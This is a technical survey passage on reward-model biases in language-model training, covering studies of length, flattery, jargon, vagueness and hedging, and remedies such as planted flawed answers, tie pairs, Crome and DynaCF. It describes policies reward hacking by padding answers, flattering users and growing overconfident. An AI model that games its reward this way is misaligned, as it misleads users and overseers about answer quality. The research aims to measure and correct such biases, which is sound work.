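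Li and colleagues also trained policies against General-Verifier, a generative reward model that reasons before giving its verdict, and all five runs collapsed. When a policy's solution broke off before reaching an answer, the reward model supplied one in its own reasoning and approved it. Training on truncated answers should correct this mistake, but nobody has tested this with General-Verifier. Li and colleagues' earlier test with the ten phrases had found a false positive rate of almost zero for General-Verifier, which gave no sign that the runs would collapse. Zhao and colleagues had measured rates of up to 87.0% for the same reward model and phrases. Neither paper explains the disagreement, but it is a reason not to treat Master-RM's low rates as a substitute for a training run.

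## Do padded, vague or flattering answers cure a reward model's taste for style?

Cutting an answer short removes its substance. A developer can also keep the substance and add style, hoping to teach the reward model that more words, or warmer ones, don't make an answer better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) with five features common in language models' writing. The examples below apply them to the museum question.

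| Feature | What the rewrite adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words that carry no information | "To find the total, we need to add up what everyone in your group has to pay. Adding all of this up, the total comes to £42." |
| Structure | Lists and similar formatting | "1) Adults: £24, 2) Children: £18, 3) Total: £42" |
| Jargon | Technical terms that the reader doesn't need | "Aggregate admission expenditure, net of juvenile concessions, is £42." |
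| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user, or praise | "You're so right to check this before your visit! The total is £42." |
| Vagueness | Many general remarks in place of a few specific ones | "The cost depends on several factors, such as the size of your group and any discounts." |

Only the vague answer leaves out the £42. The others are as correct as the plain answer, and some readers would prefer the list.

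### Skew and miscalibration

For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write two answers to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people then voted on each pair. For vagueness, the researchers themselves voted, because the questions were about research on language processing.

The skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with more of the feature. People have a skew too, and the ideal reward model would match it rather than have a skew of zero. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of the human voters. Suppose there are five pairs, each with a padded and a plain answer:

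| Preferred answer | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Padded | Padded | Plain | Plain | Plain | 40% | – |
| Reward model A | Padded | Padded | Padded | Plain | Plain | 60% | 20% |
| Reward model B | Plain | Plain | Padded | Padded | Plain | 40% | 80% |

Model B scores the padded answer higher exactly as often as people prefer it, but almost always in pairs where people prefer the other answer. A developer who looked only at skew would choose model B over model A.

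### Why GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice

If GPT-4o adds flattery to an answer that contains typos, it will probably correct the typos as well. Comparing the result with the original would then attribute the effect of better spelling to flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this with a method from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024). They had GPT-4o add the feature to the original answer, then remove it from the rewritten one, and compared the two rewrites.

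Suppose a reward model gives an answer 5 points and deducts 1 for typos, and its score doesn't depend on flattery. The original answer has typos and scores 4. The flattering rewrite also fixes the typos, so it scores 5, and comparing it with the original makes flattery seem to be worth a point. The second rewrite, with no flattery and no typos, also scores 5, so the difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is the correct value for flattery.

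Reber and colleagues show that the side effects cancel on average if they are equally likely in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature. Typos fit these assumptions well, but vagueness is a harder case because the second rewrite has to replace the details that the first removed, and the new details may be better or worse than the originals. The structure results are also in question because the paper's printed prompt for removing structure is a copy of the prompt for removing flattery. This is probably a printing error, but if GPT-4o really received that prompt, many of the "plain" answers may still have contained lists.

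### What the reward models preferred

The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and all had been trained on a public collection of preference data that included OffsetBias. They still preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people did so in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, and people preferred them about as often. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

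Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with preferences on these pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answer with more of the feature always wins, and −1 that it always loses. The average was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the reward models tended to score answers with more of these features higher, while people slightly preferred answers with less of them.

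Some of this may come from the training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers was structured, human labellers preferred it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. But for length, vagueness and sycophancy, the labellers favoured the trait about as often as people voting on the rewritten pairs did, so the labels alone don't seem to explain why the reward models and the voters disagreed. Another possible cause appeared in the earlier simulation, where the reward model gave length more weight because length stood in for quality that the model measured poorly.

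### Rewriting the rejected answer or the chosen one

As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected ordinary training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Each new pair ranks the original chosen answer above this rewrite. For the museum question, the chosen answer might give the correct total of £42, and the rejected one might count the children at full price. GPT-4o might then rewrite the rejected answer as "You're so right to check this before your visit! Two adults pay £24 and three children pay £36, so the total is £60."

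The two answers already differed in quality before GPT-4o added the flattery, so they are not a minimal pair. A minimal pair would consist of the correct answer and a flattering version of it, with the original ranked higher. The better design depends on what the reward model should learn.

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer 2 points above the wrong one and adds 1.5 points for flattery. If the rejected answer is a flattering rewrite of the wrong answer, the margin δ is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the pair's weight in training is about 0.38. Training can lower the loss by giving fewer points for flattery or more for correctness. If the rejected answer is instead a flattering rewrite of the chosen answer, both answers are correct, so δ is −1.5 and the weight is about 0.82. Training can then lower the loss only by giving fewer points for flattery.

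The minimal pair therefore corrects the bias faster, but it also overcorrects more easily. Once flattery no longer affects the score, the minimal pair has δ = 0 and a weight of 0.5, so further training teaches the reward model to penalize flattery. The other pair has δ = 2 and a weight of only 0.12, and its label is safer. If the added feature is harmless, the correct answer is still better than the wrong one, whereas two correct answers that differ only in a harmless feature should form a tie pair. The other pair's label can still be wrong if the rewrite makes the rejected answer better than the chosen one, as adding a helpful list might.

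The study didn't compare the two designs. It is also unclear how the study chose the pairs for length. The paper counts the longer answer in each pair as having the feature, so there would be almost no pairs in which neither answer has it.

### What improved and what got worse

Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, plus 250 ordinary examples for structure and for jargon. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Results varied widely by feature.

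| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, though both changes could be noise. The intervals are probably too wide, because they were calculated as if the scores before and after training came from different pairs.

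The two increases still make sense as overcorrection. The reward models had favored structure about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so there was no excess to remove. But the feature always appeared in the losing answer in the new pairs, so training lowered its value anyway.

Even the improvement for jargon may be smaller than it seems. After training, the reward models preferred the jargon version in about 22% of pairs, close to people's 21%. A model that preferred jargon in a random 22% of pairs would disagree with people on about 0.22 × 0.79 + 0.78 × 0.21 = 34% of pairs. The fine-tuned models' miscalibration was at least 33%, since it started above 50% and fell by 17 points. The models seem to have learned to prefer jargon less often, but there is little sign that they learned when it is appropriate.

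The repair left average RewardBench scores essentially unchanged. A combined version, with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, scored about 0.9% lower on RewardBench and reduced all three skews, though the length skew was still 45.2%.

The same GPT-4o prompts produced the flaws in both the training pairs and the test pairs, so the results don't show how the reward models would treat padding from another source. The test corrected for GPT-4o's side effects by rewriting answers twice, but the training pairs had no such correction, since only their rejected answers had gone through GPT-4o.

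### Ordinary data as a control, and answers that nobody rewrote

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the fine-tuned reward models only with the originals, so some of the benefit could have come from any extra training. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) also kept the chosen answer and added a stylistic flaw to the rejected one, as Bharadwaj and colleagues had. They then removed pairs in which the flaw was missing or the chosen answer was no longer better. To control for the effect of extra training, they fine-tuned the same reward models on an equal number of ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of common ways to exploit a reward model.

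| Reward model | Before | After ordinary pairs | After pairs with added flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7 billion parameters) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Training on ordinary pairs alone accounts for 60% to 71% of each gain. Adding flawed responses raised the two older reward models' scores by another 2.5 to 3 points, but made almost no difference to the newest model's score. The newest model's accuracy on the benchmark's sycophancy questions fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

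*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran a harder test, using real chatbot answers that nobody had rewritten. It collected 1,000 pairs in which people had voted for the shorter answer, even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. Five reward models scored the voters' choice higher in only 32.8% of these pairs. Fine-tuning on synthetic pairs aimed at length, flattery and similar features raised this to 37.0%. Another fine-tuning method, which built extra pairs from the existing data without writing any flawed answers, reached 37.6%. Training on planted stylistic flaws therefore helped only a little with natural ones, and no more than a method that didn't use them.

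Liu and colleagues got a better result without training the reward model. They found directions in its internal representation that vary with features such as length or flattery, and reduced their weight in the final scoring layer. Agreement with the voters rose to 50.8%. However, they had an advantage because they chose which features to correct after seeing the test answers, though not the votes.

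Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor He and colleagues trained a policy with their repaired reward models. Liu and colleagues trained a policy based on Qwen3-4B with both the original RM-Mistral-7B and their edited version. With the original, the average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, and a separate judge found more needless wordiness and slightly more flattery. With the edited version, answers averaged 285 words and contained less flattery than before training. This shows that a reward model's preference for style does affect the policy and that correcting it can help. It is unknown whether a correction learned from flawed answers would do the same.

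Policies can learn to pad their answers from the scoring criteria as well as from a reward model's taste for style. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained to satisfy a checklist scored better on the checklist but lost to the original model in overall comparisons. The checklist rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, so even a judge that applied it correctly would have encouraged padding.

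### When agreement is a merit

Praising a sensible question adds nothing to an answer, but agreeing with the user is appropriate when the user is right. *One Bias After Another* tested how five reward models responded to users' suggested answers, using questions that each model could answer without help. The models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time when it was wrong, and between 60% and almost 100% of the time when it was correct. Removing a single internal direction for agreement, much as Liu and colleagues did for other features, could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

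Pairs in which the agreeable answer always loses would have the same drawback. The training set also needs pairs in which the user is right and the answer that agrees wins. Bharadwaj and colleagues' 500 sycophancy pairs mainly concern tone, so they don't teach a reward model to distinguish justified agreement from unjustified agreement.

### When a hedge is a flaw

Similarly, hedging is a flaw only when the answer is known. If the user has given all the prices, "I'm not sure, but I think the total is £42" is a poor answer. If the user hasn't said what a ticket costs, a confident "£42" is worse than the hedged version. A rule that always ranks hedged answers lower would therefore penalize honest uncertainty.

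Some reward models behave as if they had already learned that rule. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters who supplied preference data also tended to reject hedged answers. Training data can also bias a reward model towards hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model to prefer politer answers, which happened to contain 37% more hedging words. This unintentionally raised the correlation between the model's preferences and hedging from 0.07 to 0.26.

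Adding hedges only to rejected answers would therefore be risky. He and colleagues come close to doing this, since their list of flaws includes adding "precise uncertainty ranges or caveats" to seem more credible. Their example answer gives a confidence of 80–90% that nothing in the question supports, which is a real fault, but their description of the flaw also covers justified ranges.

*One Bias After Another* proposes a fairer standard, which ranks four versions of an answer from best to worst:

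1. Correct and direct
2. Correct and hedged
3. Wrong and hedged
4. Wrong and direct

All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

The ranking gives a policy a reason to hedge only when it is unsure. Call the four scores a, b, c and d, in the order above, and let p be the probability that the policy's answer is correct. A direct answer has an expected score of pa + (1 − p)d, and a hedged one has pb + (1 − p)c. Hedging is therefore better when

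p < (c − d) / ((a − b) + (c − d)).

If a confident answer scores 3 when right and −2 when wrong, and a hedged answer scores 2 when right and 0 when wrong, the policy should hedge when its answer is less than two-thirds likely to be right. But if the reward model always scores the hedged version lower, even when the answer is wrong, hedging lowers the expected score however unlikely the answer is to be right.

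A fair set of examples for the museum question would therefore rank "The total is £42" above "I'm not sure, but I think the total is £42", and "I'm not sure, but I think the total is £47" above "The total is £47". These are minimal pairs, and the hedged answer is preferred in only one of them. A third pair should rank the hedged £42 above the direct £47, so that confidence never outweighs correctness. If the reward model can't distinguish the right total from the wrong one, the first two pairs cancel out and train it to give the hedge no weight, which is a reasonable outcome.

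### Training on stated confidence in both directions

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, trained reward models on pairs of this kind. They took ordinary preference pairs with a clear difference in quality and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of each answer. The chosen answer with high confidence had to beat the same answer with low confidence, and the rejected answer with low confidence had to beat the same answer with high confidence. The loss for each original pair is

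L = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

Before this training, the reward models rated even rejected answers higher with a high confidence score than with a low one. Afterwards, the one model that Leng and colleagues examined rated rejected answers higher with a low confidence score, and it ranked answers without confidence scores about as well as before.

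They then trained policies and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On school mathematics problems, a policy based on Llama 3 8B that reasoned before answering had a calibration error 6.44 points lower than one trained on the same prompts with the original reward model, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. This is direct evidence that synthetic pairs can change what a policy learns. But when the policy answered the same problems without reasoning, it was right only 12% of the time and remained extremely overconfident, with a calibration error of 84 points.

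The chosen answer also isn't always correct. If both answers in a pair are wrong, the loss still rewards high confidence in the better one. The study did not test hedges in the middle of a sentence, which are harder to recognise than a number at the end of an answer.

Even a fair reward may not teach a policy when to hedge. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) use a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being correct is above λ / (1 + λ). When *Honesty over Accuracy* only stated the rule in the prompt, with penalties as high as 25, none of 11 models ever chose "I don't know" on 1,273 medical questions, although their accuracy was between 24% and 74%.

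*Honesty Is a Race* used the rule as the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. With a penalty of about 0.6, the policy answered nearly every school mathematics problem. With a penalty of about 9.4, answering was still worthwhile if the policy had at least a 91% chance of solving the problem, but it said "I don't know" at least 99% of the time, including on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

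## What has to stand beside the flawed answers to prevent overcorrection?

If flattering answers always lose in the added pairs, the reward model can overcorrect and penalise flattery instead of ignoring it. Two results hint at this. Agreement with people on structure and flattery got slightly worse after Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair, and the OffsetBias model got some familiar-knowledge pairs wrong.

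The Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent the drift toward overcorrection, so other training pairs have to keep the reward for flattery at zero. Developers also have to monitor features that the pairs don't cover, since a policy that can no longer gain from flattery may find another way to raise its reward.

### Balanced data can overshoot too

One remedy is to balance the data so that answers with the feature are preferred as often as they are rejected. Singhal and colleagues (2024) tried this for length, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. On WebGPT, a dataset of answers to open-ended questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, so the reward model ended up slightly favouring short answers. Its accuracy on preference pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On another dataset, the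 correlation hardly moved (0.67 to 0.62), but accuracy fell by 6.9 points.

Bu and colleagues (2025) then trained a policy with a length-balanced reward model. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. A judge preferred this policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and those of a policy trained with the unbalanced reward model in 45%. Some long answers win because they contain more, so removing any link between length and preference can remove real information about quality along with the bias.

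### When the pressure moves to another feature

Lamparth and colleagues call it "bias substitution" when a remedy reduces one bias but shifts the policy towards another without improving its answers. To demonstrate this, they trained a policy based on Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model and subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each setting.

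| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on the trivia questions | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became less accurate and more confident on open questions. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which makes answers longer and which reward models tend to score lower anyway.

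This reading is less certain because most of the change was in accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher stated confidence. The accuracy figure for the strongest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The researchers chose the size of the penalty by hand instead of matching it to the reward model's bias toward longer answers, so it may simply have been too large. The experiment clearly shows harm outside the targeted feature, but it is weaker evidence that the policy had found a new feature to exploit.

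#### Why a fixed test set can't detect it

A simplified model from the same paper shows how removing one bias can strengthen another. Suppose an answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, each measured on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1 in the starting policy's answers. The reward model's score is

a × length + b × confidence + w × quality,

although only quality matters. Let ρ be the covariance of length with confidence in the starting policy's answers, let τ be the covariance of length with quality, and let confidence and quality be unrelated. If the features follow a normal distribution and the KL penalty has strength β, the trained policy's averages are

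confidence = (ρa + b) / β, quality = (τa + w) / β.

Removing the length bias sets a to zero, which changes average confidence by −ρa/β and average quality by −τa/β, where a is its original value. If longer answers tend to be more hedged, ρ is negative and confidence rises, even though its weight b has not changed. The reward for length had kept confidence down by favouring long, hedged answers.

The result therefore depends on how the features go together in the policy's own answers:

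| In the starting policy's answers | Length unrelated to confidence | Length related to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are worse | Quality rises | Quality rises, but confidence shifts |
| Longer answers are better | Quality falls | Quality falls and confidence shifts |

The reward model and the correction are identical in all four cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove that any test on a fixed set of answers therefore gives the same result for each case, even if the test uses the true quality of every answer. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to train a policy, or at least select answers by best-of-N, and then measure several features of the resulting answers. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting policies. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with all the measurements needed to show that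 it had removed a bias without shifting pressure onto other features.

Length and sycophancy are also related in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A reward for brevity might therefore encourage endorsement. In the length-penalty experiment, however, the policy did not become clearly more likely to change its answer when a user objected.

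#### A correction that worked on average and failed within prompts

The paper also tests a published correction that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across answers to many prompts, this reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In one small reward model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones.

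The two measures can differ because some prompts need longer answers. A request for a history of the museum will get longer answers than a question about ticket prices, and a curve fitted to both partly reflects this difference between the prompts. On school mathematics problems, the same correction left all five reward models favouring longer answers. When one of them was used to choose among 64 answers, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

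These experiments tested a penalty and corrections to finished reward models, and none trained a reward model on flawed answers. But padded answers that always lose also reduce the weight a, so they could have the same side effects. A developer who adds padded answers to the training data should at least compare long and short answers to the same prompt, and measure more than their length.

### How a tie pair holds a feature at zero

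A tie pair gives a reward model a reason to stop at zero. Its loss is the average of the losses for the two opposite labels:

L(tie) = −½ [log σ(δ) + log σ(−δ)].

The derivative of the loss is σ(δ) − ½, which is zero only when the scores are equal. The loss at that point is log 2, or about 0.69. It rises to 0.81 when the scores differ by 1 point and to 1.13 when they differ by 2, whichever answer scores higher.

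Tie pairs limit overcorrection but don't completely prevent it. Suppose a training set contains only pairs of equally good answers, one plain and one flattering. In a share p of them the plain answer is labelled better, and the rest are ties. Setting the average derivative to zero gives the number of points that the best-fitting reward model adds for flattery:

log((1 − p) / (1 + p)).

| Share of pairs that flattery loses | Points added for flattery |
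|---|---|
| 100% | Falls without limit |
| 50% | −1.1 |
| 20% | −0.4 |
| 10% | −0.2 |
| 0% | 0 |

Even with four ties for every losing pair, the reward model deducts 0.4 points for flattery that does no harm. The calculation also assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the tie pairs from the others. If it can, it may score flattery as neutral in the ties and keep rewarding or penalising it elsewhere.

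### Crome's edited answers and borrowed questions

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents Crome, a method that combines flawed answers, improved answers and tie pairs. Crome separates attributes that cause an answer's quality, such as accuracy, from "spurious" ones that merely accompany it, such as length. Developers don't have to list the spurious attributes, which helps because they would not have predicted some of them, such as mentions of goblins.

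Crome starts from about 60,000 ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) reads the question and both answers, then names five attributes that matter to the question. In one example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format matters here because the user asked for a table, but for most questions a table would only be decoration. Choosing the attributes separately for each question avoids teaching the reward model that tables are always good or always bad.

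The same model then edits the answers along one attribute at a time. It makes the chosen answer worse and labels the original as better. It also improves the rejected answer and labels the improved version as better. In the global warming example, the less accurate version says greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", and the less concise one repeats itself. With five attributes and two answers, each original pair yields about ten edited pairs.

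The improved answers help prevent overcorrection. Incomplete answers tend to be short and padded ones long, so degraded answers alone could teach a reward model a rule about length. Improved answers reverse both associations, because an answer can win by becoming longer and more complete or shorter and less repetitive. With improved answers included, rewritten text also wins in some pairs and loses in others.

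For the tie pairs, Crome takes two answers to one question and places them under an unrelated one. For example, "The total is £42" and "You're so right to check this before your visit! The total is £42" could be placed under a question about getting red wine out of a carpet. Neither helps, so they should get the same score, however much they differ in tone. The pairs take almost no work to make because nobody has to write a new answer. Crome builds them from both the original and the edited answers, so side effects of the editing, such as a change in length, also appear in pairs where they must not affect the score.

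Finally, a reward model trained on the ordinary pairs filters the new ones. Crome keeps a preference pair if this model gives the intended winner less than an 80% chance of winning. It keeps a tie pair if the model gives either answer more than 70%. The final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original one. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs and the tie loss on the ties, with equal weight. (The 2025 version of the paper prints the tie term with the wrong sign, which would push the scores apart, but the text makes the intention clear.)

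However, a reward model can learn to score answers equally under unrelated questions and still favor flattery under the right one. Suppose it multiplies an answer's relevance by the sum of its quality and a bonus for flattery. Under an unrelated question, relevance is zero, so both answers score zero and every tie pair has the lowest possible loss. Under the right question, the flattering answer still gets its bonus. The paper nearly acknowledges this when it explains that the ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. It would take an experiment to find out whether the ties do more than that.

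### Crome compared with RRM

The main comparison is with robust reward model training (RRM), an earlier method that borrows whole answers from other prompts. In some RRM pairs, the preferred answer is relevant to the prompt and the rejected one is borrowed. The borrowed answer is rejected even if it is long, polished and full of lists, so style no longer predicts which answer is preferred. In other pairs, both answers are borrowed and labeled a tie, much as in Crome. Crome mainly adds edited answers, which differ in one attribute while staying on topic.

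The first three rows of the table give accuracy on RewardBench for pairwise models, which take both answers together and pick the better one. The last three are for ordinary reward models, which score each answer separately. All the models are based on Gemma 2 9B, and each figure is the average of three runs.

| Model and training data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
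| Pairwise, ordinary pairs | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |
| Separate scores, ordinary pairs | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| Separate scores, RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Separate scores, Crome | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

Crome beats RRM by 5.3 points with the pairwise model but by only 2.0 with the kind of reward model usually used to train a policy. The 2.0-point lead comes almost entirely from safety, and Crome scores 3.3 points lower than RRM on Chat Hard. The pattern was similar with two other base models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Crome did better on safety and reasoning in all six comparisons, but worse on easy chat questions in five and on Chat Hard in three. Chat Hard consists largely of off-topic answers, and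 RRM's borrowed answers train the reward model to score such answers lower.

Part of Crome's gain may come from the editing model's knowledge, which RRM doesn't draw on. Each edit contains a judgement about what makes an answer accurate or safe. When the researchers replaced Gemini with the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, Crome's pairwise lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

reWordBench is a better test of overcorrection than RewardBench, which doesn't measure it directly. It changes the wording or layout of RewardBench's prompts and answers in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as adding quotation marks, typos or a paraphrase. The researchers had to rebuild it from its published description. The pairwise model scored 60.0% with ordinary data, 64.7% with RRM and 72.7% with Crome, and the separate-score model scored 61.5%, 65.7% and 69.8%. So Crome reduced sensitivity to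 irrelevant changes, including many that its training data didn't target. Accuracy on new pairs from the original dataset fell by only about one point.

#### What happened under selection pressure

The researchers also used the pairwise models to choose among 4 to 32 answers from a Gemma policy, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answers. With 32 candidates, Crome's choice beat RRM's in 45.46% of comparisons and lost in 22.01%. With four, it won 28.03% and lost 14.13%.

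Nearly all of the growth in Crome's win rate came from a drop in ties. Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner, whether there were four candidates or 32. The paper treats the growth as a sign of robustness, but Crome's advantage only held steady as selection became stronger, which is still encouraging.

A second test used WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. Choosing from more candidates therefore made the answers less safe with all three reward models, though the decline was slower with Crome. Crome's advantage didn't come from favouring refusals in general, since with 32 candidates the policy refused 6.0% of harmless requests with Crome and 5.8%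 with the ordinary model.

The 2026 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* adds policies trained with direct preference optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues report that a policy trained for three rounds with Crome reached a win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, compared with 52.4% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. The Crome policy's answers were also about 4% shorter. This is some of the best evidence that a mixture containing planted flaws can improve a trained policy. However, it comes from a single starting policy, and without measurements of confidence or sycophancy, a shift to another bias can't be ruled out.

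#### What the ties contributed

To find out how much the tie pairs mattered, the researchers trained a version of Crome without them and three versions with different kinds:

- Unrelated question: two answers appear under a question that neither addresses.
- Paraphrase: a model rewords an answer, and the two versions tie.
- Matched content: a model rewrites the rejected answer to be as good as the chosen one while keeping its style, and these two tie.

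Every version with ties did better than the one without on both RewardBench and reWordBench. The version without ties contained both improved and degraded answers, so edits in both directions weren't enough by themselves. The paper shows these scores only as graphs, which makes it hard to tell how much each kind of tie added.

Unrelated-question ties gave the best result on RewardBench, and matched-content ties gave the best on reWordBench, which fits the gap described above. Both answers in a matched-content tie are relevant, so a reward model can't satisfy the tie by learning to ignore style only when an answer is off topic. However, the tie label may be wrong, because a rewritten answer may still be worse than the one it should equal, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning. The researchers also trained a version with equal numbers of both kinds of tie, which might cover these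 weaknesses, but it led on neither benchmark.

#### The assumptions behind the theorem

The paper also offers a theorem to explain why edits along a few causal attributes could protect against a large number of unknown spurious ones. When an edit changes accuracy and leaves length exactly as it was, length can't explain the difference in score, so a model fitted to such edits has no reason to give it weight. The part of the error that depends on the amount of data is proportional to

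√(log(k + ℓ) / m),

where k is the number of causal attributes, ℓ the number of spurious ones and m the number of edited examples. Because of the logarithm, unknown attributes add little difficulty. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious ones to 10,000 requires only about twice as many examples.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that every attribute is either present or absent, and that the true reward depends only on single causal attributes and pairs of them. It also assumes that training uses exact differences in true reward, whereas real preference data record only which answer is better. Its most important assumption is that each edit changes one causal attribute and no spurious ones. Real edits break this assumption, since adding a missing step to the museum answer also makes it longer. The paper uses such side effects to justify tie pairs, so the theorem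 describes an ideal case where those pairs would hardly be needed.

### Reducing the weight of suspect pairs

Crome filters its pairs before training begins, but a reward model's biases can change as it learns. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures those biases during training. It makes stylistic edits to the chosen answers to find which ordinary pairs the reward model is ranking by style, then reduces the influence of those pairs. It adds no flawed answers.

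A program edits each chosen answer by removing headings, repetition, flattering phrases and similar features. It discards edits that change too much of the text, and in mathematics and code it also discards any that lose a number. During training, the current reward model scores the chosen answer, its edited versions and the rejected answer. The pair's sensitivity s is the average change in the margin δ, plus a penalty for each edit that reverses the ranking. The pair's loss is then multiplied by

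weight = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose a flattering £42 answer scores 0.9 points higher than a wrong one, and the lead falls to 0.4 without the flattery. The sensitivity is 0.5, so the pair counts half as much as usual. If removing the flattery instead put the answer 0.2 points behind, the sensitivity would be 1.1 and the pair would get the minimum weight of 0.1.

With a reward model based on Qwen3 4B, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.0% to 73.1%. The gain was largest when the wrong answer had the more attractive style, where accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. That is no better than guessing, so the reward model still could not put substance above style. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on the same comparisons. When the right answer had the better style, the 4B model's accuracy barely changed (91.3% to 91.1%), so there was no sign of overcorrection. The extra scoring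 added 12 to 13% overhead to training.

Accuracy in this experiment depended heavily on when and how often Liu and colleagues measured the sensitivities. Measuring them once, before training, gave an overall accuracy of 66.4%, which is worse than with no correction. Measuring them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and repeated updates gave between 70.6% and 73.1%, with more frequent updates doing better. This is a concern for any method that selects flawed answers by testing a reward model once, as both OffsetBias and Crome do, because the pairs that expose the model's weaknesses at the start may not be the ones that help later.

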